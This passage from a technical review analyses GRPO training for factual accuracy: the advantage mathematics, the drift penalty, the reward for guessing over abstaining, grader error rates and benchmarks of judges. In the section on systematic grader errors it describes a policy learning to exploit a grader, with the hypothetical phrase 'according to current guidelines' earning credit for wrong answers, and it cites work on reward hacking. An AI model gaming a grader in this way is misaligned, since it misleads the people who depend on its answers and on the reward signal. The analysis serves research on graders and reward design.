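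| Verdicts without reasoning (Su and colleagues) | Question, gold answer and last line of the response | Match or no match, from a 72-billion-parameter model | Cross-entropy on the verdict | 0 or 1, or the probability of a match |
| Verdicts with reasoning (Ma and colleagues) | Question, gold answer and extracted final answer | Match or no match, from Gemini 2.0 | Not stated; normally cross-entropy on every token | Reasoning, then yes or no |
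| Ratings (Li and colleagues) | Gold answer and response, without the question | Rating from 1 to 5, rescaled | Squared error | A number between 0 and 1 |
| Rubrics from gold answers (Gunjal and colleagues) | Question, response and rubric | None | None, because the grader is a prompted judge | Weighted share of criteria met, or a rescaled rating |
| Rubrics from pairs (Liu and colleagues) | Question, two responses and a generated rubric | Filtered rubrics and the preferred answer | Cross-entropy on the rubric and on the verdict | "A is better" or "B is better" |
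| Verdict training with GRPO | Question and one or two responses, with or without a gold answer | Known verdict | GRPO objective, with a reward for the right verdict | Reasoning, then a verdict |

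## What the mathematics of GRPO implies about learning facts

The algebra of GRPO determines part of what the policy can learn from a grader's scores, whichever grader developers choose. The derivations here mostly use the simplest reward, 1 for an answer the grader accepts and 0 for one it rejects. They leave out the clip, which has no effect on the first update from a batch.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

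Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right and the grader marks them all correctly. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so the advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

With 2 right answers out of 8, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard convention and sets the advantages to zero. The group then affects the policy only through the drift penalty, if there is one.

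Bay and Yearick (2026) call such groups silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$ and samples its answers independently, a group is silent with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. The table gives the probability that a group has at least one right and one wrong answer.

| Chance that one answer is right | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
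|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of 8 on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. The share also depends on the prompt. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reported that a small base model got only 0.08% of school arithmetic answers right with one prompt, which would make 99.4% of groups of 8 entirely wrong. A different prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers. The 99.4% and 80% figures assume that every question has the same success rate. If some questions are easy and others nearly impossible, more groups are silent than these figures suggest.

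GRPO can therefore strengthen a right answer only after the policy has produced it. The text of the gold answer plays no part in the update. In contrast, each step of fine-tuning a model to imitate the gold answer raises the probability of that text, however unlikely it was before. As a simplified example, suppose one parameter, the log-odds, sets the chance of a right answer, which starts at 0.1%. An imitation step has a gradient of 0.999 on that parameter. The average GRPO gradient with groups of 16 is about 0.004, some 260 times smaller.

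This matters most for obscure facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also prove, for a simplified model of the first stage of training, that the error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For many of these facts, right answers are probably rare among the policy's samples.

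GRPO could still teach a birthday by luck. A policy that guessed evenly among 365 dates would hit the right one in about 4% of groups of 16, and the lucky answer would then have an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) treats such large advantages as a fault because they give great weight to answers that are right by chance rather than by reasoning. In mathematics this can reinforce a bad method, whereas a lucky guess at a birthday reinforces the correct date, along with any false explanation that came with it. Trial and error stops working when there are too many possible answers to find the right one by chance, as with the title of a dissertation.

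A group's update can be small even when one answer has a large advantage. Bay and Yearick prove that the update equals the difference between the average gradients of right and wrong answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are right, but 0.24 when 1 in 16 is right.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, consider the extreme case of a policy that always gives the same wrong answer. Its gradient is zero, so training leaves it confidently wrong. They also argue that rare right answers make training unstable, because the update is usually zero and occasionally large. Strictly, the variance is high only relative to the average update. At a 1% success rate, the standard deviation of a single-sample update is about ten times its mean.

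These results assume standard GRPO and a grader that gives only 0 or 1. Partial credit leaves fewer groups without a learning signal, because answers with one, two or three of the anaphylaxis facts receive different rewards. But if no sampled answer mentions the outer thigh, none of those differences comes from that fact, so the rewards don't favour mentioning it. Li and Ng add a reward for each sentence of reasoning that agrees with a source such as Wikipedia, which can provide a signal even when every final answer is wrong.

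Other variants deal with silent groups directly. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), DAPO detects them and samples again, while RL-ZVP builds non-zero advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token. Resampling generates extra answers and discards the silent groups, so every group in an update contains answers with different rewards. It can also reduce training on facts that the policy never gets right. Advantages built from token uncertainty can change the probability of a wrong answer, but they contain no information about the right answer.

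*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong questions and performance across training checkpoints. This would be expected if groups that give no learning signal held training back, but it's weak evidence of cause because a weaker checkpoint would fail more questions anyway.

### How far the drift penalty lets an answer rise

The effect of the drift penalty is easiest to derive for the standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which subtracts the penalty from the average reward. For one question, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the policy gives it. The objective is

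$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Now define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition to give $r(y)$ and substituting it into the objective leaves $\beta\log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and a divergence is never negative, so the best policy is exactly $\pi^*$. It multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

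Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 0.02 and $\beta$ is 0.25. A reward of 1 multiplies its probability by $e^4$, about 54.6, while wrong answers keep a factor of 1. After rescaling, the right answer has a probability of about 0.53.

Partial credit works the same way. If answers A, B, C and D from the anaphylaxis example each start with probability 0.25, training with rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 changes their probabilities to about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. The dangerous answer D almost disappears, but the policy would still omit the second dose about a quarter of the time.

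If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, the answer stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any string a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is whether the policy ever samples the answer. At $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula would raise a right answer's probability from one in a billion to almost 99%. But with 16 samples per group, the starting model would need about 60 million groups on average to produce that answer once. The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach.

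GRPO also has a different optimum from the one just derived, as Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and near a settled policy its penalty behaves like the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. For right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups, the chance $p$ of a right answer settles where

$$\beta\,(p-p_0)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

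and $p_0$ is the starting chance. With $p_0=0.02$ and $\beta=0.25$, $p$ is about 0.94 instead of 0.53. Even a right answer that starts at one in ten thousand would end near 0.94, compared with about 0.005 under the exponential formula. Dividing by the standard deviation greatly magnifies the reward for a rare success, so the penalty restrains GRPO much less than its weight suggests. Vojnovic and Yun likewise conclude that at the common setting of 0.04, the reward may largely determine the result. Their analysis ignores the clip and assumes that the starting model gives some probability to every answer the policy can give.

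*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves more generally that the policy GRPO converges to is more likely to succeed than the starting model. That proof, too, is about the end point of training under idealised conditions.

Many current runs have no drift penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on images and text using GRPO with rubrics and no such penalty. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also omits it from the GRPO objective. At $\beta=0$, nothing in the objective opposes putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate, the clip and the length of training. Removing the penalty lets the probability of known answers rise further, but it doesn't supply an answer that the policy never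 samples.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

When the policy doesn't know an answer, developers might prefer abstention to a wrong answer, but the usual reward doesn't encourage abstention. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then answering with confidence $p$ has an expected reward of $p$. Abstaining has an expected reward of 0, so guessing is better whenever $p > 0$. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a test-taker might hold about the correct answer.

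Now let a wrong answer cost $c$ points. Answering has an expected reward of $p-c(1-p)$, which is above zero only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues write the same rule the other way round, choosing a threshold $t$ and setting the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. (Their 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

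The effect on GRPO shows up in a single group. Suppose that one of eight answers is right, four are wrong and three abstain.

| Answer | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.65 | 1.98 |
| Abstains | −0.38 | 0.54 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.90 |

Without a penalty, GRPO discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering wrongly. The advantages of the five guesses add up to 1.13, so the update favours guessing even though only one of them was right. With a penalty of 1, they add up to −1.62, and the update favours abstaining.

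The penalty also affects groups with no right answers. If five answers are wrong and three abstain, all eight earn zero under the usual reward, so the group provides no learning signal. With the penalty, the abstentions get an advantage of 1.29 and the errors get −0.77. GRPO can therefore teach a policy to admit that it doesn't know a fact, even when GRPO cannot teach it the fact. The policy must already abstain sometimes, because a group of eight wrong answers provides no signal with or without the penalty.

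Developers could reward abstention instead of penalising errors. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers have the same threshold as scores of 1, 0 and −1. They also give the same advantages, because GRPO removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

That rescaling can weaken the effect of a penalty for wrong answers. Vojnovic and Yun point out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on which reward is higher. If one answer guesses and the other abstains, the guess has an advantage of +1 when right and −1 when wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The confidence threshold for guessing is therefore always 50% in a group of two, and it approaches $c/(1+c)$ only as groups grow.

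Kalai and colleagues mainly criticize how models are tested, because developers use scores on public benchmarks to choose between models and methods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) followed this up by testing Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how abstentions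 would be scored, the safeguard improved all four models' results at every penalty.

In the same experiment, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose when the safeguard was absent, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each scored below zero, which is worse than if it had never answered. The threshold formula assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate, and these models were poor at this. A penalty stated in a test also differs from one applied in training. Training with a penalty could change how well the policy judges its own knowledge, or it could just make the policy abstain more often on everything.

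The incentive to guess also may not be the only cause of false answers. Li and Ng compared models with and without heavy reasoning training and found more hallucinations in the reasoning models. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. A penalty for wrong final answers would discourage those errors but wouldn't identify the faulty step. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that several post-training methods have reduced hallucinations even though benchmarks reward guessing.

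### Random and systematic errors in the grader

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that it accepts a wrong answer with probability $e_w$ and rejects a right one with probability $e_r$, whatever the policy writes. Right answers then earn $1-e_r$ on average and wrong ones earn $e_w$, so the expected gap between them is

$$(1-e_r)-e_w=1-e_r-e_w$$

If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Right answers still get more reward on average, and enough samples will reveal the difference. The gap disappears when the two error rates add up to 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when they add up to more than 1, the grader rewards wrong answers more than right ones and training makes wrong answers more likely.

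GRPO divides the 0.7 gap between the average rewards of right and wrong answers by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, so the effect of grading errors depends on how often the policy is right. When half of its answers are right, the errors reduce the average difference in advantage from 2.0 to about 1.4, close to the 30% loss that a gap of 0.7 suggests. When only 1% are right, they reduce it from about 10 to 2.3, a loss of more than three quarters. At that success rate, the grader accepts 10.7% of all answers, and fewer than 8% of the accepted answers are right. Random errors therefore do the most harm on the obscure facts for which GRPO already has the weakest signal.

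False acceptances also create a learning signal in groups where every answer is wrong, which would otherwise give none. With these error rates, the grader accepts at least one answer in about 81% of groups of 16 wrong answers, and the update reinforces it. If the errors are random, no wrong answer benefits more than another on average, so the effects should roughly cancel out over many updates. They may not cancel out in a short run that visits each question only a few times.

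*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) injected errors at these rates into GRPO training on mathematics. One correction subtracts the false-acceptance rate from each reward and divides by $1-e_r-e_w$, which restores the correct average reward. On a measure that gives the policy eight attempts at each problem, this correction beat uncorrected training and came close to training without errors. Applying the same subtraction and division to every reward doesn't change the advantages in standard GRPO, so the gain must come from a departure from the standard calculation or from chance.

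Real graders seldom make purely random errors. A rule that rejects "epinephrine" does so every time, and the policy can learn to write "adrenaline" instead. That habit is harmless, but the same process can reward false answers. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but 90% of wrong answers that contain the phrase "according to current guidelines". If the phrase appears in 1% of wrong answers before training, the overall false-acceptance rate is 10.8%, and a check of the grader would find little wrong. But a wrong answer with the phrase earns more reward on average than a right answer. GRPO would make such answers more common, and the false-acceptance rate would rise towards 90%.

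The reassuring formula fails here because the error rates depend on what the policy writes. Yu and colleagues contrast training, where any systematic grading mistake becomes an incentive for the policy, with ordinary testing, where a misapplied rubric only adds noise to the scores of a fixed set of answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the proof that GRPO raises the chance of success. The proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so success means only that the grader accepts the answer, even if it does so by mistake.

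### From one fact to another

All of these derivations consider one question at a time. In a language model, the same parameters produce the answers to every question, so an update about anaphylaxis also changes, slightly, what the policy writes about asthma or the French Revolution. For a small step of size $\eta$, an answer $y$ to question $x$ with advantage $\hat A$ changes the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to question $x'$ by about

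$$\eta\,\hat A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The product of the two gradients measures how much the answers depend on the same parameters in the same direction. GRPO's formula determines $\hat A$, but the product depends on what the network has learned, and no general theorem gives its value. It could be positive for two questions about the same drug and close to zero for questions about two unrelated birthdays. It could also be large for answers that share a common habit, such as sounding certain.

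This leaves open whether training can bring out a fact that the policy almost never produces at first. Training on other questions might help the policy retrieve facts it has stored, and so raise its chance of answering this question correctly from 0.01% to 5% without a single success on it. Bay and Yearick confirmed their formulas in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, but each prompt was only a number that set a success rate, so the simulation could not test whether retrieval improves in this way.

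Even in mathematics, researchers disagree about how much such training adds. Some argue that the starting model already contains all the correct reasoning and that training only makes it more frequent. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that starting models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. When they counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained model did better than its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Another language model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks.

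Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does, and that groups are large and include both right and wrong answers. The first condition is plausible for a proof or a calculation. It is of little use for a fact such as a birthday, because no reasoning leads from a person's name to the date.

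Direct evidence of transfer also comes from reasoning tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic physics problems, once with reinforcement learning and once by imitation of a larger model's solutions. Both trained versions beat the starting model on every test set. Imitation helped mostly on problems like those in training, while reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from human sources. Methods for solving physics problems can carry over to new problems in a way that facts like birthdays can't, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict anyone else's.

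## Tests of reward models on fixed sets of answers

Before any training, developers can test a grader on a fixed set of answers they already know to be right or wrong, to estimate how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Every grader marks the same answers, so their results are directly comparable.

### Agreement with people on short answers

Su and colleagues had two prompted judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, mark responses to 6,000 college exam questions against gold answers that experts had written. A plain agreement rate can mislead when most responses are wrong, because two judges that reject almost everything will agree almost every time. The team therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

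$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall acceptance rate but decided independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, values of 0.81 and above count as "almost perfect".

Suppose two judges each reject 71% of responses. By chance they would both reject about 50% and both accept about 8%, so $p_e$ is roughly 0.59. If they actually agree on 93.2% of responses, kappa is about 0.83.

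GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with each other with a kappa above 0.87 on the college questions and above 0.85 on 9,000 school mathematics questions. The team also compared both judges with human annotators on 500 of the college questions. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 93.2% of responses, with a kappa of 0.834, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed on 92.9%, with a kappa of 0.827. The judges agreed with each other slightly more than with the annotators, which could be because they share some mistakes, although the samples were different.

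Taking the majority of up to ten verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on each response made almost no difference. Voting cancels out random errors, so most of the remaining errors are probably systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors.

Agreement was lower in the applied sciences, a group that includes medicine and pharmacy. The kappas were 0.767 for GPT-4o and 0.726 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both below the threshold for "almost perfect" agreement. The group had only 98 responses, so the difference from other subjects could be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that the gold answers to the college questions average about four words. Su and colleagues leave open how well graders agree on longer and more complex answers, and a gold answer containing the four anaphylaxis facts is already much longer than four words.

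### How much the gold answer helps

A judge can reach the right verdict by comparing the response with the gold answer or by working out the correct answer itself. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same judges with and without the gold answer. Its 1,000 questions come from 41 sources and cover general, logical and mathematical reasoning. Each question has a gold answer, one correct response and one incorrect response, so guessing would score about 50%. At least two people checked whether each response was correct.

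| Judge | Accuracy with the gold answer | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Qwen3-32B made five times as many mistakes without the gold answer (21.1% instead of 4.2%). Qwen3-1.7B with the gold answer did slightly better than Qwen3-235B-A22B without it, although the larger model has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The smallest model in the table did worse than guessing with or without the gold answer, so a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from one.

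Many of these questions are reasoning problems, which a capable judge can solve without the gold answer. Removing the gold answer would probably hurt the judge more on obscure facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which it can't work out by reasoning.

Even with the gold answer, judges were less accurate on text answers than on numerical ones. GPT-4o marked 94.8% of numerical answers correctly and 90.8% of text answers. It scored 85.3% on the text answers that it had to compare by meaning, which are the most like factual answers. Math-Verify, a widely used program that checks answers by rule, scored 85.6% on numbers but only 51.6% on text. Judges also often rejected responses that gave the right values in a different order from the gold answer. Such a judge might reject "Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania" because the gold answer lists Estonia first.

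Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its accuracy on the benchmark was 94.0%, slightly above the larger model's 92.4%.

Yan and colleagues also built a harder set. They started with about 1.45 million responses, selected those on which five strong judges had split three to two, and kept 1,000 after human checks. Only 29% of these responses are correct, an imbalance the team attributes to a tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers. A program that rejected every response would therefore score 70.9%. GPT-4o did only slightly better, at 72.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did much worse, at 54.7%. The best judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.9%.

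The harder set is a poor basis for ranking the five judges used to select it. Each case split them three to two, so if they repeated their original verdicts, at most three would be right on each case and their average accuracy could not exceed 60%.

### Reward models that never see a gold answer

VerifyBench can also test reward models that score an answer without seeing a reference answer. Each test pairs a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, and the reward model should score the correct one higher. Four general-purpose reward models did so for 62.4% to 69.6% of the pairs, compared with 88.5% to 93.3% on RewardBench, an older benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. Two domain-specific reward models scored higher on VerifyBench, at 75.9% and 78.0%, but lower on RewardBench. A high score on a general preference benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model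 will score correct answers above incorrect ones.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) has a factuality section that tests whether a reward model can recognise hallucinations. The researchers used best-of-N sampling to check whether the benchmark predicts anything useful. In this method, a language model writes several answers to each question, and the one the reward model scores highest is used as the response. This improves the output without changing the language model's parameters.

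Across reward models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average performance on the best-of-N tasks, and the factuality section had the highest correlation of any section. The correlation was lower for PopQA, a set of short questions about individual people, places and works, many of them obscure. PopQA results also correlated less with the other tasks, so the lower correlation may not be due to a flaw in the benchmark. It may arise because best-of-N sampling, like GRPO, helps only if at least one of the sampled answers contains the fact.

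### Matches that depend on the question

Whether two answers match sometimes depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + π and 1 + 3.14, which are different answers to a problem that requires an exact value, though an applied problem may allow the rounded one. "6.79" can match the gold answer "6.79Nm" if the question asks for a torque in newton metres. Factual questions raise the same difficulty. If the gold answer is "14 July 1789", then "1789" is enough for someone who asked what year the Bastille fell, but not for someone who asked for the date.

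Zhao and colleagues tried to learn such conventions from a judge's repeated mistakes. They ran a judge based on GPT-5.4 Mini on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped the recurring errors. GPT-5.5 then proposed a rule for each group, stating when the rule applied, how to compare the answers, and when to leave the decision to the judge. Rules that were precise enough became small programs that could accept, reject or abstain, and the rest went into the judge's instructions. The team kept a program only if it introduced no new errors on the 5,000 examples, and froze the whole system before the final tests.

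On four benchmarks, including both VerifyBench sets, the judge's average accuracy was 91.0% with its standard instructions and 91.3% with the revised ones. Adding the programs raised it to 93.1%. They decided 32% of the cases and corrected 149 of the judge's mistakes. All 2,665 of their decisions agreed with the benchmarks' verdicts, which is surprising and would be worth checking independently. The programs abstain when a match depends on a synonym, so the judge would still decide whether "epinephrine" matches "adrenaline".

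The group of rules that improved accuracy most covered invalid or conflicting responses, such as those that give no final answer or more than one. When the team sent these cases back to the judge, average accuracy fell by 0.43 percentage points. This suggests that prompted judges sometimes give credit to responses that contain no usable answer.

The team examined 80 cases in which the system still disagreed with the official verdict, and attributed 53 to labelling problems or real ambiguity and 27 to the system. Small differences between graders that already score above 90% on these benchmarks may therefore mean little.

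This kind of benchmark also can't show what happens when the gold answer is wrong. VerifyBench scores a judge on whether it correctly decides if a response matches the gold answer, so a judge that accepts a false response because it matches a false gold answer is marked correct. In training, the same judge would reward that false answer every time the model gave it.

### Judging long answers with a rubric

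Gunjal and colleagues used their 3,027 pairs of approved and deliberately worsened health answers to test whether rubrics help judges identify the better answer. Judges of several sizes rated each answer from 1 to 10, and a judge was correct on a pair if it rated the approved answer higher. The judges used no rubric, a rubric that a language model had written from the gold answer, or a rubric that it had written without seeing the gold answer.

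Judges of every size did better with a rubric written from the gold answer than with no rubric, and the smaller judges improved most. Rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge, without the gold answer, also helped, but less.

The test may somewhat overstate how well the best rubrics work. HealthBench's gold answers are the approved answers themselves, so a rubric written from one probably lists some of the facts that the editing removed or changed. Ties also count as failures. A judge without a rubric might give both answers an 8, so a rubric could raise the judge's test score just by leading it to use more of the scale. The results also measure more than factual accuracy, because some edits changed only tone or structure.

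Picking the better of two answers is also easier than producing the reward in explicit aggregation, which requires a separate verdict on each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested these verdicts in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions before they trained it further. Candidate judges then marked each answer against its rubric, and the team compared their verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

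The table shows these results alongside the same models' accuracy on VerifyBench. "Wrong credit" means the judge accepted a criterion the panel rejected, and "missed credit" means the reverse.

| Judge | VerifyBench accuracy | Medicine: agreement | Wrong credit | Missed credit | Science: agreement | Wrong credit | Missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.9% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
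| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94.0% | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The four judges are within three points of each other on VerifyBench but as much as 30 points apart on rubric criteria. Comparing a short response with a gold answer evidently takes different skills from checking a long response against a list of criteria, and a good result on the first task is weak evidence of a good result on the second. The two tests also differ in their prompts and in who supplied the correct verdicts, which may account for some of the gap. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their main experiments.

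The error columns show shares of all judgements, so in each field they add up with the agreement figure to about 100%. Converting them to the error rates $e_w$ and $e_r$ from the earlier calculations requires knowing how many criteria the answers met. For example, if the panel found that 30% of the medical criteria were met and 70% were not, GPT-4o-mini would have credited about 15% of the unmet criteria (10.3 out of 70) and missed about 23% of the met ones (6.8 out of 30). It would then have been less reliable on the met criteria, even though it wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly withheld it.

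Under the same assumption, the average difference in credit between a met and an unmet criterion, $1-e_r-e_w$, would shrink from 1 to 0.63. It would be 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B but 0.44 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which would credit more than half of the unmet criteria.

Each panel member's agreement with the other two was between 95% and 97%, but the panel can still be wrong because models can agree on a mistake. The team therefore also tested the judges against roughly 3,200 verdicts from medical experts and a similar number from science experts, using answers from older GPT-4 models. The measure was macro-F1, which scores a judge's accuracy on passes and fails separately and then averages the two, so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate.

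The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 against the experts' verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, with just over 80 in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 respectively. These results confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge. They also suggest that GPT-OSS-120B would agree with a doctor less often than its 92% agreement with the panel implies. Part of the shortfall may come from the experts, since Mahmoud and colleagues note that human raters score in the same range against one another on similar tasks.

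### From a fixed test to a training run

Results on fixed answers can help predict how training will go. Yan and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with five different graders. Graders that had done well on VerifyBench, such as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, led to larger gains on other mathematics tests, while weaker ones could leave the policy worse than before. The experiment covered only one small policy, in a subject where most answers are easy to compare.

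A fixed test measures a grader's accuracy only on the kind of answers the test contains. VerifyBench's answers came from 22 existing language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues took theirs from a policy that had not yet trained against any of the graders. Accuracy on such answers is a fair guide to how a grader performs at the start of training, but a much weaker guide to how it performs later, when the policy has learned which answers the grader rewards. Experiments that follow a grader through training show that its verdicts can become less reliable.

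A test can also be too small to reveal a rare weakness. Suppose only one ordinary answer in 10,000 would trigger a weakness in a grader. A test of 2,000 answers has an 82% chance of containing no such answer, and a single one would change the measured accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. The medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used five passes through 12,519 questions, with 16 answers to each question per pass, or about a million answers. Around 100 of those would trigger the weakness even if GRPO did not make such answers more common.

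## Training experiments on questions with one short answer

Questions with a gold answer of a few words give the clearest test of whether GRPO can make a policy more factual, because the answers are easy to grade accurately and researchers can count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Even so, a policy may give more right answers because it retrieves stored facts more reliably, because it guesses more often, or just because it words its answers in a form that the grader accepts.

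### Recall of facts outside the training questions

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each question asked for one fact. The policy could not look anything up and was instructed to give a single entity without reasoning first. It wrote five answers to each question, and a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each answer 1 if it meant the same as the gold answer and 0 otherwise.

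The questions came from four public collections: Natural Questions (real search queries), TriviaQA (quiz questions), PopQA (questions about many obscure people, places and works) and SimpleQA (deliberately hard questions). To rule out memorised training facts, the team removed any test question that a language model flagged as covering the same fact as a training question. This cut the Natural Questions test set from 3,610 to 3,300. The table shows accuracy on each collection before and after training.

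| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 16 points in all nine combinations outside SimpleQA. The table gives one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs, but nine gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. Training on one collection also improved results on the others, except SimpleQA. On Natural Questions, PPO did about as well as GRPO, and a 72-billion-parameter model gained just as much, rising from 34.6% to 49.6%.

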